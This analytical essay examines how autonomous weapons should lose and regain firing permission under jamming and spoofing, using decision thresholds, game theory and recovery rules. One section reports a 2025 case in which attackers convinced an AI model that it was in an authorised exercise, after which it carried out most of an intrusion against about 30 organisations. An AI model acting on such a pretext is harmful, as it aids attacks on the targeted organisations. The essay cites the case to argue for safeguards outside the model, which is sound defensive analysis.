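An enemy might also control the timing of a mistake. Oktenli warns that if a weapon regains full permission after one good reading, an enemy can influence when it is allowed to act by switching interference on and off. The enemy could jam the munition while it has a clear view of the launcher, then stop as the launcher drives behind a row of lorries. A policy of shrinking authority can therefore reward attacks on sensors too, if it restores permission too easily.

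### When holding fire costs more

The best reply to the reward argument is that defenders under missile attack may lose more by holding fire, as the sailors aboard USS Stark did, than through mistakes.

On the night of the Gettysburg's error, the carrier group also shot down two real anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. If the cruiser had lost its authority to fire whenever its IFF was unreliable, it could not have defended the carrier for much of its time there. Its mistake destroyed a jet but killed nobody, while a cruise missile that reached a ship could have killed dozens.

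The Patriot record also supports the reply. In 2003, batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. In 1991, a single Scud had killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran. In Kuwait in 2026, one of the drones that got through killed six Americans. The two Patriot errors killed three people between them, and the mistaken attack on the F-15Es killed none.

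But these crews had options between shooting at everything suspicious and not shooting at all. The British inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Criteria written for Iraq's actual weapons might also have spared the Tornado while still letting the battery fire at ballistic missiles. They would not have protected the Navy fighter, which the system mistook for a ballistic missile.

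The Defense Science Board accepted that a largely automatic system would be needed against heavy missile attacks. But in 2003 the Patriots had few missiles to stop among thousands of friendly flights. The Board recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft, and did not propose removing the crews' authority to fire.

The reply is therefore strongest for a ship or battery facing a large raid with few friendly aircraft nearby. It is much weaker for a loitering munition over a public road, which has no crew at risk if it waits, unless the launcher it is looking for is about to fire.

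## When each argument wins: a worked comparison

Supporters of the safe-zone argument worry about the enemy targets that a weapon spares by holding its fire, while supporters of the reward argument worry about the people it hits by mistake. A small calculation can weigh both losses together. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real weapon.

### The threshold for firing

Suppose a track is hostile with probability p. Hitting a hostile target gains M, hitting a wrong one loses L, and holding fire scores 0. The expected value of firing is then

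pM − (1 − p)L

Firing is better than holding when this is above zero, which means that

p > L / (L + M)

If a mistake is as bad as a hit is good, the weapon should fire when the target is more likely hostile than not. If a mistake is nine times as bad, the probability that the target is hostile has to exceed 0.9.

The value of 0 for holding fire is only a baseline. A ship that holds its fire against a real missile may lose dozens of sailors, and the calculation accounts for those losses by including in M the lives that a hit would save.

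This rule is a simple case of signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no decisions based on noisy readings. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) sets out the general version, in which the best threshold depends on how common real signals are and on the value of four outcomes: a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct decision to do nothing. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies the same theory to an autonomous weapon that must engage or abort.

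Economists have derived the same rule for retaliation against cyberattacks. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model a defender who sees signs of an attack and has several suspects. The defender gains y by striking the guilty suspect and loses 1 − y by striking an innocent one. It should strike a suspect only if the probability that the suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − y, which is the formula above with M = y and L = 1 − y.

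### Two weapons under the same jamming

Suppose a track is as likely to be hostile as not, so the odds are 1 to 1, and a sensor then reports that it is hostile. If the sensor isn't jammed, the report multiplies the odds by 20, which raises p, the probability that the track is hostile, to about 0.95. Jamming reduces that factor to 3, so p rises only to 0.75.

The first weapon is a loitering munition looking for a launcher near civilians. Here M is 1 and L is 9, so the threshold is 0.9. The second is a ship's gun during a missile attack, where M is 4 and L is 1, so the threshold is 0.2.

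| | Threshold | Clear sensors, fires | Jammed, holds | Jammed, fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munition near civilians | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Ship under missile attack | 0.2 | 3.76 | 0 | 2.75 |

The munition's owner loses 0.52 per reported track to jamming if the munition holds its fire when jammed, and 2.02 if it keeps firing. Holding fire does give the launcher a safe zone, but this does less harm than the mistakes the munition would make by firing while jammed, so the reward argument wins. For the ship, the loss from jamming is 3.76 under a holding rule and 1.01 under a firing rule, so the safe-zone argument wins.

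With these sensors and these starting odds, jamming changes the right decision only if a mistake is between 3 and 20 times as bad as a hit is good. Below 3, the weapon should fire whether or not its sensors are jammed. Above 20, it should hold its fire even with clear sensors, so jamming gives the enemy no extra protection.

The ship's result depends heavily on the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles. Suppose the ratio is 20 to 1. A clear report raises the odds of a missile from 1 to 20 to even, and the ship should fire. A jammed report raises them only to 3 to 20, so p is 0.13 and the ship should hold. At 4,000 to 1, the ratio in Iraq in 2003, even a clear report would leave p at about 0.005.

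Oktenli uses a similar pair of cases in the Modern War Institute essay, a short-range defence facing a saturation attack and a loitering munition near civilians, and argues that they need different rules for regaining permissions. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* applies the reasoning about the ship to land defences. It argues that requiring a person to approve every intercept in a saturation drone attack can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules. That is plausible when nearly everything in the air is hostile, but the article gives no casualty figures.

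In Pandey and Muniraj's simulation, interceptions dropped under uncertain sensing. This result covers only one side of the calculation, because p was always 1 and L never mattered. It supports the safe-zone argument for a closed sector under attack, but not for a road that buses use.

Holding fire may also mean waiting for a better look. If waiting a minute would reveal for certain what the jammed munition was tracking, the munition could strike only if the target was hostile, and waiting would be worth 0.75. For the ship, waiting for the same certainty would be worth 3, only slightly more than the 2.75 it gets by firing at once. The ship should therefore wait only if the chance of losing its shot while waiting is below about 8%.

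### Changing the evidence without changing the threshold

In both cases the jamming lowered p from 0.95 to 0.75 but did not change the threshold. A p of 0.75 still meets the ship's threshold but not the munition's, so only the ship may still fire. A commander can therefore set each threshold before the mission and apply it whether or not the enemy jams.

A rule that forbids all firing under jamming in effect raises the ship's threshold from 0.2 to more than 0.75, while one that preserves all permissions lowers the munition's from 0.9 to less than 0.75. Neither change is based on how much harm a mistake or a missed target would do.

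The threshold should change if those values change. Suppose the possible launcher is raised and pointing at a town, so destroying it is now worth 4. The threshold falls to 9/13, or 0.69, and the munition may fire on the jammed report. The danger to the town justifies the lower threshold, and would justify it even without jamming.

People may not separate evidence from threshold so completely. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) had volunteers play a soldier in a computer game and try to shoot only enemies. Friends and enemies differed in uniform, rifle, direction of movement and whether they paused. In most rounds, two of the ten figures on one side had a feature that normally belonged to the other. This did not measurably change how well volunteers told friend from foe, but it slightly changed how ready they were to shoot.

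Bryant and Smith conclude that the volunteers became readier to shoot when enemies had misleading features and more cautious when friends did. The direction is doubtful because they interpret positive bias scores as readiness to shoot, while their formula gives positive scores to people who shoot less. The shifts from the volunteers' initial behaviour were also too small to detect reliably. The experiment is at most a hint that confusing evidence can move a person's threshold for shooting. The volunteers shot at 15 to 25% of friends throughout, including in rounds with no misleading features.

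A radar also has a threshold, which may need to change under jamming. *Game Theory in defence applications* (2021) describes work by Bachmann and colleagues on a contest between a radar and a jammer. The radar's operator chooses how strong an echo must be to count as a detection and how much of the surrounding signal to use for comparison. The jammer's operator chooses the jammer's power and how widely to spread it. Bachmann and colleagues calculate each side's best choices and identify conditions under which each succeeds. These choices affect how many false blips the radar shows, and so how much a blip should change p, but not how bad it would be to shoot down an airliner.

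The game is also zero-sum, so one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. That suits a contest over detection but not the decision to fire, because killing a bus driver may harm the army that does it without helping the enemy much.

Spoofing is harder to handle than jamming because the software may apply the wrong factor. Suppose a munition's sensors appear clear but its report is spoofed and worthless, so the true odds are still 1 to 1. Firing then has an expected value of −4. If the chance of spoofing is more than about 12%, the munition should not fire even on a report that looks clear.

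### Jamming as evidence of hostility

Jamming can raise or lower p, depending on how often such jamming accompanies hostile tracks compared with innocent ones.

Suppose three in ten hostile aircraft jam a ship's radar as they approach, and one in a hundred innocent aircraft appears to. Finding the emitter on the approaching aircraft then multiplies the odds that it is hostile by 30. Much weaker evidence would be enough for the jammed munition. The odds that its target vehicle is hostile are 3 to 1 and must exceed 9 to 1 for it to engage, so finding an emitter on the vehicle would be enough if hostile vehicles were more than three times as likely as innocent ones to carry one.

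Interference over a whole region has a factor of about 1, because it affects every track there, hostile or not. War on the Rocks advises forces to treat degraded GPS as a baseline condition, and notes that criminal groups inside the United States have used jammers to disrupt trucking. A crew that raised its estimate for every track under such interference would treat airliners and lorries as more suspicious just because they were in the region.

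Many real cases fall in between. Interference might start just as a track appears, or seem to move with it. The crew then needs to know how often that happens by chance. With only a rough bearing on the transmitter, they also may not be able to tell which of two neighbouring vehicles carries it.

An enemy can also fake this evidence by hiding a cheap jammer on a bus. Baliga and colleagues study false-flag cyberattacks, in which one attacker imitates another. They find that, other things being equal, an imitator prefers to copy an attacker whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence pointing to that attacker is more convincing. Their imitator wants to escape punishment, while the enemy with the bus wants to provoke a mistaken strike, but both gain most by faking evidence that others trust. If armies treated an emitter as sufficient proof of hostility, enemies would have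 more reason to fake one, and the evidence would become less reliable.

Missing evidence needs similar care. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, the defender has a single ambiguous warning sign and the attacker attacks a quarter of the time. When the defender gains a second sign that sometimes proves guilt, the attacker attacks a third of the time. The ambiguous sign is now less convincing when that proof is absent, so the defender retaliates less often on the ambiguous sign alone. A crew with a new sensor that sometimes identifies aircraft beyond doubt could likewise start to discount its older radar. But if jamming has blocked the new sensor, the lack of an identification shows very little, and the crew should give the radar report as much weight as it deserves by itself.

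### Who stays in a jammed area

The starting odds can also change, because people react to jamming. Suppose a valley contains eight launchers and eight lorries, which gives odds of 1 to 1. The enemy jams the valley and keeps its launchers there for protection. Six lorry drivers leave, perhaps because they expect a battle. The odds are now 4 to 1, and a jammed report raises them to 12 to 1. The value of p is then 0.92, so the munition may fire again, at an expected value of 0.23.

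A safe zone can therefore stop working once the enemy depends on it. Baliga and colleagues find something similar in their model, where suspicion falls on whoever attacks more than the others, as well as on whoever the technical evidence points to. As more launchers gather under the jamming and fewer other vehicles remain, less evidence is needed to conclude that any one vehicle is a launcher.

If the drivers can't leave, the odds stay at 1 to 1, p stays at 0.75 and the munition has to hold its fire. The break-even point is three launchers for each lorry, so the enemy could shelter up to 24 launchers among eight lorries trapped in the valley. That gives the enemy a reason to close the roads. The law forbids using civilians as shields, but the munition's owner would still have to respect the trapped drivers' protection.

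The commander also needs to know that people have left. Some may stay because they have no fuel or are looking after someone too ill to move. If the commander assumes odds of 4 to 1 when they are still 1 to 1, each strike has an expected value of −1.5. On these numbers, the commander should be about 87% sure that the six lorries have gone before letting the munition fire. The jamming makes that harder to check, so a count from before it started, or from a scout outside the jammed area, may be more useful than another look through the munition's camera.

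### Known and secret rules

The comparison so far assumes that the enemy jams regardless of the rule. If the enemy knows the rule, that may affect whether it jams. Suppose it wants only to protect its launchers and, all else equal, would slightly prefer not to jam. It will jam a munition that is known to hold its fire when jammed. If the army could convince it that the munition would fire anyway, jamming would no longer protect the launchers, and the enemy might stop. The munition would then have clear sensors and earn 0.52 per reported track instead of 0.

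This is the best version of the safe-zone argument for a weapon near civilians, because the threat could prevent the conditions that make firing dangerous. But the army has to carry out the threat whenever it fails, at a value of −1.5 each time. If the enemy would always jam against a holding rule, the threat is worthwhile only if it stops about 74% of that jamming. Few threats are likely to deter that much jamming when the enemy also jams to stop other drones. An enemy that wants the army to kill civilians would have a reason to jam more, and the legal rules on doubt would forbid many of the shots.

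A promise can be worth making even when keeping it means choosing a worse move. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives a small example with two players and two moves each. One of the first player's moves always scores less than the other, whatever the opponent does. Without promises, the first player avoids that move and scores 1. If the first player commits to using it half the time, the opponent changes its move and the first player scores 2.5 on average.

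Baliga and colleagues find that a defender who can commit in advance always deters at least as well as one who cannot, and retaliates more after some signals. But it may be best to promise less retaliation after ambiguous signals, because a larger share of them are false alarms once attacks become rarer. The result applies only loosely to munitions, since the defender is responding to an attack that may already have happened, while a munition that fires would be starting one. Still, it does count against a blanket promise to fire under jamming.

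Commitment may work better when an army applies it to its checks. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys models that are useful here because the party under inspection can manipulate the data. In a version from *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover, and the other side can count them. If the inspector openly commits to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. The inspector gains from this when catching a violation would be bad for both sides.

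Suppose an army has a scout drone that jamming can't blind, but can fly it on only one of two nights. If the enemy sees it fly on the first night, the enemy's launchers are safe on the second. When the penalty for getting caught equals the reward for going undetected, von Stengel's formula gives a one-in-three chance of flying on the first night. The army can publish those odds without revealing which night it will choose. This provides some deterrence without requiring the army to threaten to fire at anything it can't identify.

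Whether an army should publish its rules depends partly on how well it understands the enemy. Korzhyk and colleagues model a defender who assigns patrols to possible targets, as police do with checkpoints at Los Angeles airport. If any patrol can also cover just part of its route, the best strategy to announce is also sound when the attacker can't observe it, so the defender doesn't need to know whether anyone is watching. This result often fails if the attacker can hit several targets at once, as an army with many launchers and jammers can.

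*On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System* (Nikoofal and Zhuang, 2015) compares disclosure with secrecy when the defender is unsure what a terrorist values. Disclosure helps considerably only if the two sides value targets similarly. When their values differ a lot, secrecy is safer because it leads the defender to give every target some protection. An army may likewise not know whether its enemy mainly wants to save launchers or to provoke mistakes. Publishing a firing rule would deter an enemy that wants to save launchers but encourage one that wants to provoke mistakes.

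In other models, the defender sometimes does better with partial secrecy or deliberate vagueness. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) report earlier results showing that honest disclosure is at least as good as secrecy when each side knows the other's situation, but that secrecy or deception can be better when the defender has private information. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, find that a defender that can't reliably identify attackers sometimes gains by sending unclear signals about its ability to retaliate.

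None of these models includes civilians who need to know what a weapon might do near them, or allies who have to fly past it. An army could publish the standard of certainty it requires and keep secret which sensors count towards it. But the enemy can learn much by trial and error, so the army shouldn't depend on a rule that fails once the enemy knows it.

### Putting lives on one scale

All these results depend on M and L, which no instrument measures. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) discusses choosing in advance how much evidence an action requires, using a commander's radar as one example. In its main example, from the analysis of spectral lines, requiring decisive evidence keeps false alarms rare but leads to fewer than 40% of real cases being detected. In the radar example, a false alarm might mean shooting down one's own pilot, so "values are inherent in the use of these diagrams".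 A commander can use better statistics to see how many misses and mistakes each threshold would produce, but not to determine how many misses are worth accepting to avoid one mistake.

People also weigh mistakes differently over time. The Office of Technology Assessment found that friendly fire caused 24% of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. That share seemed much higher than in earlier wars and suddenly drew attention to the problem. Bryant and Smith list effects beyond the deaths themselves, including lower morale, hesitation to use supporting weapons and strained alliances, so a commander who counted only the people in the aircraft would set L too low.

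The scale also does not show who bears the risk. The ship's M consists largely of its own sailors' lives, while the munition's L falls on drivers and passengers who had no part in the decision. An army may be tempted to give its own people more weight, and the formula sets no limit on how much. If M is 99 and L is 1, the formula allows firing at a track that is 98% likely to be innocent. Many people would reject that result however valuable the target was, and Haque's minimum standard of evidence would rule it out.

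One fix is to add a fixed minimum, whatever M is, so that a weapon may fire only if p exceeds both L/(L + M) and, say, 0.5. The munition's threshold stays at 0.9. The jammed ship may still fire at p = 0.75, but if jamming made its reports worthless, p would fall to exactly 0.5 and the ship would have to hold fire. Under the formula alone, it could have fired, with an expected value of 1.5. The minimum would therefore allow an enemy to stop the ship from firing by jamming its sensors completely, which would put the sailors at risk.

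## How permissions should shrink and return

A weapon's evidence can fail and recover several times in one flight. Suppose smoke drifts across the targeted rocket launcher, the munition's software withdraws permission to strike, and the view clears four seconds later. Someone must decide before launch whether the munition may strike as soon as the view clears, after a wait, or only after an operator has looked again.

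In an August 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposes the rule "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Under this rule, a weapon should lose a permission as soon as the evidence for it fails, and regain it more slowly.

### Losing a permission

Designers would start by listing the evidence that each action needs. For the loitering munition, tracking might need only a working camera. Reporting a target to artillery might also need a position accurate to 20 metres. A strike might need all of that plus a confident match to the target type, a position inside the approved area and an operator's message less than a minute old. Lawyers and commanders would review the list before the weapon enters service, so that they can find problems before an accident, such as a hospital's protected zone that depends on satellite navigation.

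When a piece of evidence fails, the software removes the permissions that depend on it and keeps the others. For example, a munition that loses its satellite fix can keep following the launcher with its camera.

If a failed check immediately removes permission to strike, frequent false alarms can leave a munition without it much of the time. Suppose a camera check produces false alarms at random, once a minute on average, and permission takes 30 seconds to return. The munition then has permission only about 61% of the time, even without enemy interference. With one false alarm every ten minutes on average, it has permission about 95% of the time.

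A munition two seconds from impact may be unable to abort safely, and a late turn could carry it into a nearby house. Designers have to set the last moment at which aborting does less harm than continuing.

### Getting it back

Oktenli accepts several grounds for restoring a permission: evidence that stays valid over time, corroboration from an independent source, fresh input from an operator, or some combination that suits the mission. A single good video frame after half a minute of bad ones would not be enough.

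The restored permission would apply only to the evidence it was based on. If the sensor frame, target track, position estimate, software model or policy changed before the shot, the permission would lapse and the software would have to check again. For example, the munition might regain permission on a clear view of the launcher, labelled track 7 by the tracking software. Smoke then briefly covers the launcher, and when it thins, the software assigns the number 7 to a lorry. If the permission were tied to the track number, it would now cover the lorry.

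Applied literally, this rule would cancel the permission 25 times a second, because an ordinary video camera produces a new frame every 40 milliseconds. In practice, the software would repeat the check on each frame, or the designers would define how much may change between frames before the permission is cancelled.

Oktenli also wants testers to attack the recovery rule. They would check whether jamming fools the image classifier, which existing Pentagon test rules broadly cover, and also plot the weapon's permissions over time during an attack. It would be especially useful to find the pattern of interference that takes the least effort to keep a permission withdrawn, and the shortest false signal that restores it.

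### Hysteresis

A household thermostat might switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. With a single setting of 20 degrees, a draught could make the boiler start and stop every few seconds. Engineers call it hysteresis when a system enters a state at one threshold and leaves it at another.

Suppose a munition may strike only if it estimates at least a 0.90 probability that its target is a launcher, and its estimates over six seconds are 0.91, 0.89, 0.92, 0.88, 0.93 and 0.96. With this single threshold, permission to strike changes four times. If the munition loses permission below 0.90 but regains it only above 0.95, permission changes twice, because the munition loses it at 0.89 and regains it at 0.96.

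Oktenli calls the rapid switching "permission flapping". A flapping munition might begin a dive, break off and begin again, using up its battery. Roboticists call a similar problem chattering. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that some safety filters switch on and off rapidly when a robot is near the edge of its safe conditions, which makes its movements jerky and wears out its motors.

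A minimum stay in the restricted state also prevents flickering. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, apply one to a robot that delivers parcels along a two-metre pavement. A learned controller normally steers. If its next move would take the robot somewhere the simpler backup controller might not be able to recover from, the backup takes over. The learned controller returns only when both of these conditions hold:

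x′ ∈ S and t ≥ t₀ + T

Here x′ is the robot's predicted next state, S is the set of safe states, t₀ is when the backup took over, and T is the minimum time the backup stays in control.

Under hysteresis, a munition that has just lost permission must hold its fire at 0.93, while one that never lost it may strike. The stricter standard makes sense because a recent failure is a sign that something may be interfering with the sensors, so 0.93 may not be an accurate probability. If it were, history wouldn't matter and the two munitions should do the same thing. In the worked comparison, a report that looked clear was no longer good enough once the chance of spoofing passed about 12%, and that chance is presumably higher just after jamming than at other times.

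### The recovery-time dilemma

Slow recovery lets an enemy block a weapon cheaply. In the earlier example, one-second bursts every 30 seconds were enough to bar a munition that needed 30 seconds of clean signal. In general, if a burst of b seconds starts every P seconds and recovery takes W seconds, the munition has its permission for this share of the time, or never if the result is negative:

(P − b − W) / P

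| Wait before permission returns | One-second burst every 30 seconds | One-second burst every 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 98% |
| 5 seconds | 80% | 90% |
| 15 seconds | 47% | 73% |
| 30 seconds | 0% | 48% |

Engineers who design control systems for jammed networks assume separate limits on how often jamming starts and how long it lasts. *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* points out that the problem has no solution if the amount of jamming is unlimited, and *Towards Stabilization of Distributed Systems under Denial-of-Service* (2017) uses the same two limits for several systems that share a network. Both limits are useful for weapons too. If a munition regains its permissions as soon as jamming stops, the harm depends on the total time the jammer is on, but if it must wait a long time after each burst, the number of bursts matters much more.

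If permission to strike returns as soon as a sensor appears to recover, it is lost only for the seconds of jamming, but one false reading is enough to restore it. Suppose smoke has made the camera unreliable, the software checks the picture once a second, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly passing. If one pass restores permission, the chance that it wrongly returns within a minute is about 95%. Requiring three passes in a row reduces that chance to about 0.7%, and requiring five reduces it to roughly one in 60,000.

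A short wait removes nearly all the random errors in this example. Real errors tend to come in runs, because smoke that fools the camera now will probably still be there a second later. The wait therefore has to outlast a typical run. But extending it from five seconds to 30 does little against a deliberate attacker. Somebody who can hold a false satellite position steady for five seconds can probably hold it for 30, so past a certain point a longer wait mostly helps the jammer.

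A munition could also require 30 clean seconds out of the last 40 instead of 30 in a row. This is similar to the averaged minimum stay that Jäger and colleagues mention, which allows some quick switches if the others are slow enough. Under this rule, a one-second burst of jamming would remove only one second from the count. To keep the munition barred, the enemy would have to jam for more than a quarter of the time, which would make the transmitter easier to find.

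This rule has a flaw, though. Attackers often jam a satellite receiver before they spoof it, according to *Self-Supervised Federated GNSS Spoofing Detection with Opportunistic Data* (2025). The clean seconds from before the jamming would count in favour of the false signal.

For position, the length of the outage is a better guide to how much checking the munition needs. With the small acceleration error used in earlier examples, inertial navigation drifts by about three millimetres in one second, less than three metres in 30 seconds and 1.1 kilometres in ten minutes. After a one-second burst, agreement to within a few metres between a satellite fix and the inertial estimate is a demanding test, and a munition that passes it could regain its permission almost immediately. After ten minutes, the same test is nearly worthless because the inertial estimate itself may be off by a kilometre. A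 false signal that starts at the true position and drifts slowly away could pass in either case.

### Whether independent evidence escapes the dilemma

If the software only waits and rechecks the same source, whoever controls that source controls the result. A second source that works in a different way removes this advantage. Suppose the munition can confirm its position in two seconds by matching a bridge and a bend in the river to a stored map. If one-second jamming bursts come every 30 seconds, it loses its permission for three seconds in each 30 and keeps it 90% of the time. A false satellite signal doesn't restore the permission unless the enemy also fools the camera. If the map matching keeps working through the burst, the munition still has evidence of its position, so the software has no reason to remove the permission.

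On these numbers, independent evidence clearly does better than waiting. But the two sources have to actually be independent, and an inertial system that took its starting point from a spoofed satellite fix is not independent of that fix. The rule also makes the munition depend on its second sensor, which has nothing to match over open sea. An enemy who knows the rule can also add smoke to the jamming. Requiring two sources makes the evidence as old as the slower one, by Monzon Baeza's decision-age measure.

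An accurate clock can sometimes provide a simple extra check. If an attacker rebroadcasts genuine satellite signals late, a receiver with such a clock may notice the sudden jump in time. But an attacker who delays only some of the satellites' signals can change the position without changing the time, so passing the clock check does not prove that the position is correct.

Only a message can confirm that the commander still wants the attack, since no sensor on the munition can show this. One encrypted message can restore this permission immediately, because an enemy without the key can't forge it and 29 seconds between bursts is plenty of time to send it. The message needs a serial number or time stamp so that the enemy can't replay an earlier approval. The operator also needs a recent picture to avoid approving a strike at a spoofed position.

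The munition can therefore have a different recovery time for each permission. It could regain its position permission after a quick cross-check, its target match after a few seconds of steady camera data, and the commander's approval after a single message. It would need a long wait only for evidence that nothing else can confirm.

Oktenli's *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026) combines several of these ideas in software. It calculates a recovery score from the trend in sensor trust, the integrity of the system's records, operator confirmation, whether the anomaly has cleared and how long the lockout has lasted. The score determines which of four recovery stages the system has reached. Staged recovery limits the damage from a false clean signal, because a munition might regain permission to track first and permission to strike last. A minimum lockout can stop permissions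 from switching rapidly on and off, but lockout length is the weakest input because the passing of time doesn't show that a signal is genuine.

### What a weapon keeps

A weapon may wait minutes for permission to engage, so it should be able to perform other useful tasks in the meantime. Oktenli uses the term "degraded-mode floor" for the actions it is still permitted to take, and suggests navigating, sensing, holding a track, repositioning, relaying data or returning to a set place.

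The floor should depend on the weapon and on what it has lost. The entries below are an illustration, not any armed force's rules.

| | Link lost | Target picture poor | Position lost | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ship's gun against missiles** | Keeps firing at fast incoming objects. Loses targets that only headquarters can identify. | Keeps firing at fast, low objects that a working sensor still tracks. Loses slow or unidentified aircraft. | Keeps firing on the ship's own radar. Loses fire near limits drawn on a map. | Keeps firing on its own radar. Loses tracks supplied by other ships. |
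| **Counter-drone interceptor** | Keeps intercepting in a sector closed to friendly aircraft. Loses new targets elsewhere. | Keeps following and reporting. Loses interception. | Keeps a chase already in clear view. Loses new chases, because it may have left its sector. | Keeps a chase by its own camera. Loses targets handed over by ground radar. |
| **Loitering munition near civilians** | Keeps tracking and flying to where the link works. Loses striking. | Keeps flying and reporting the last clear view. Loses nominating and striking. | Keeps camera tracking. Loses striking and giving exact coordinates. | Keeps camera tracking. Loses striking if its approval has a time limit. |
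| **Reconnaissance drone** | Keeps searching and bringing back pictures. Loses live reports to artillery. | Keeps recording. Loses nominating targets. | Keeps recording. Loses giving coordinates to artillery. | Keeps taking pictures. Loses reporting where moving targets are now. |

The ship's gun keeps the most permissions because the people aboard may die if it doesn't fire. The interceptor comes next in a mass raid, though its row allows more autonomy than is common in Ukraine, where weapons still rarely choose their own targets, according to The Cipher Brief.

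Even the actions a weapon is still allowed to take at its lowest permission level can do harm. Returning home requires navigation, which an enemy can spoof. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) gives the example of an American drone that came down in Iran in 2011, apparently steered there by false satellite signals, though American officials blamed a malfunction. A munition with a live warhead may also endanger its own troops if it flies over them. Circling uses up the battery, and transmitting can reveal where the weapon is. Commanders therefore have to choose the lowest permission level to suit the location as well as the weapon.

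Individually harmless permissions can also add up to an attack. In an essay from June 2026, also for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli warns that a control that checks each action separately can miss the consequence of the whole sequence. Suppose the munition's match to the launcher is too weak for a strike, but the munition may still track the object and relay its coordinates. If an artillery battery then fires at those coordinates, the lorry driver is no safer than if the munition had attacked. Relayed reports therefore need to include how uncertain the identification is, and the battery's crew has to apply its own standard of evidence.

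### Checks outside the AI model

The June essay is about AI systems that someone has tricked. It starts with a 2025 cyberattack in which a state-linked group persuaded an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of an intrusion against about 30 organisations. Oktenli concludes that a safeguard inside the model has the same blind spots as the model, so a separate mechanism, based partly on hardware that the AI can't alter, should decide whether an action has authority.

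The system would pause for a limited time before a serious action and abort if authorisation hadn't arrived. How much it could do alone would depend on the stakes. Collecting more sensor data might need no approval, while a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit consent. The system's options are to act, hand the decision to a human, hold or abort.

This design handles a link failure during the pause well because the munition doesn't treat the lack of an objection as consent. But an outside check helps against spoofing only if it uses separate evidence. If it reads the same satellite receiver as the AI model, one false signal causes errors in both.

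Defaulting to inaction also suits some weapons much better than others. A munition over a road can usually abort with little loss. Holding fire isn't the safe choice for a ship with 50 seconds to stop a missile, and shooting down the missile is as irreversible as any other strike. The June essay sorts actions mostly by the harm they might do, but the harm of not acting matters too. Oktenli's August essay partly corrects this by giving short-range defences a different recovery rule.

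Allies would need compatible rules. *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Oktenli, Global Security Review, 2026) warns that one ally's weapon might engage an object that another's would leave alone, and that an enemy could probe for the difference. It proposes that allies publish what their systems may do alone, what triggers human review and how to recall them, and that they share a tested procedure for halting any system in the force. A halt order sent by radio won't reach a weapon whose link is jammed, so the procedure would also need a rule for weapons that lose contact. Publishing the conditions would reassure allies, but it would also let an enemy learn them with less probing.

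### Halt and recover

Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, proposes a similar scheme for autonomous software agents and tries to prove that it works. In the main example, an agent gets approval to send money, but the bank flags the recipient's account before the agent acts. Fernandez argues that software should never carry an old approval forward and should work out again before each action whether it has authority.

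The check has three possible results:

- **Execute:** the software can observe everything it needs, and the conditions for the action hold.
- **Deny:** the software can observe everything it needs, and a condition fails.
- **Halt:** something it needs is missing, inconsistent or too uncertain.

If the uncertainty limit is 0.2, a risk reading with an uncertainty of 0.1 passes, while one with an uncertainty of 0.35 leads to a halt. The distinction between deny and halt is useful for weapons. A munition that detects a bus should abandon the target, which is a deny, but one that detects only smoke should halt and collect more information. After a halt, a recovery loop identifies what is missing, looks for it or narrows the action, and checks again.

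Fernandez proves that software following this loop never acts unless the check has passed, because the loop contains no other route to action. As Fernandez acknowledges, the proof doesn't show that the check is any good. If the designers left the protected zone around a school off the list, or if a spoofed position is consistent with everything else, the munition acts without violating the theorem.

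The recovery theorem guarantees that the software will leave the halt state if the missing information eventually returns, the checks finish in finite time, and everything stays available long enough to complete them. The software may then either execute the strike or deny it.

An enemy would try to break the condition that everything stays available for long enough. A jammer could alternate between blocking the link and blocking navigation, so that each kept coming back but the munition never had both. Fernandez concedes that this condition may fail against an adversary, and that the system could then halt indefinitely or switch rapidly between halting and executing. The loop has no minimum wait of its own, so it would need something like Oktenli's hysteresis.

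Fernandez also holds that in safety-critical systems, halting is always preferable to acting without established authority. That is reasonable for a bank, which can send the money the next day, but it isn't true of a ship's gun when a missile is approaching.

### Decisions made before launch

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, puts the important controls earlier. Deveraux argues that debate has concentrated too much on the last moments of a strike, when people exercise most of their judgment before they activate the weapon. The framework has four pillars:

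- **Certification:** a designated Army organisation would train and certify the people who plan for and operate autonomous weapons.
- **Authority:** policy would specify which commanders may release which weapons. Controversial ones that operate deep in enemy territory might need a joint task force or division, and others only a brigade or battalion.
- **Restrictions:** commanders would set flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and the longest time a weapon may operate without human contact.
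- **Accountability:** units would report and investigate mistakes, perhaps with a shared database like the one for aviation accidents.

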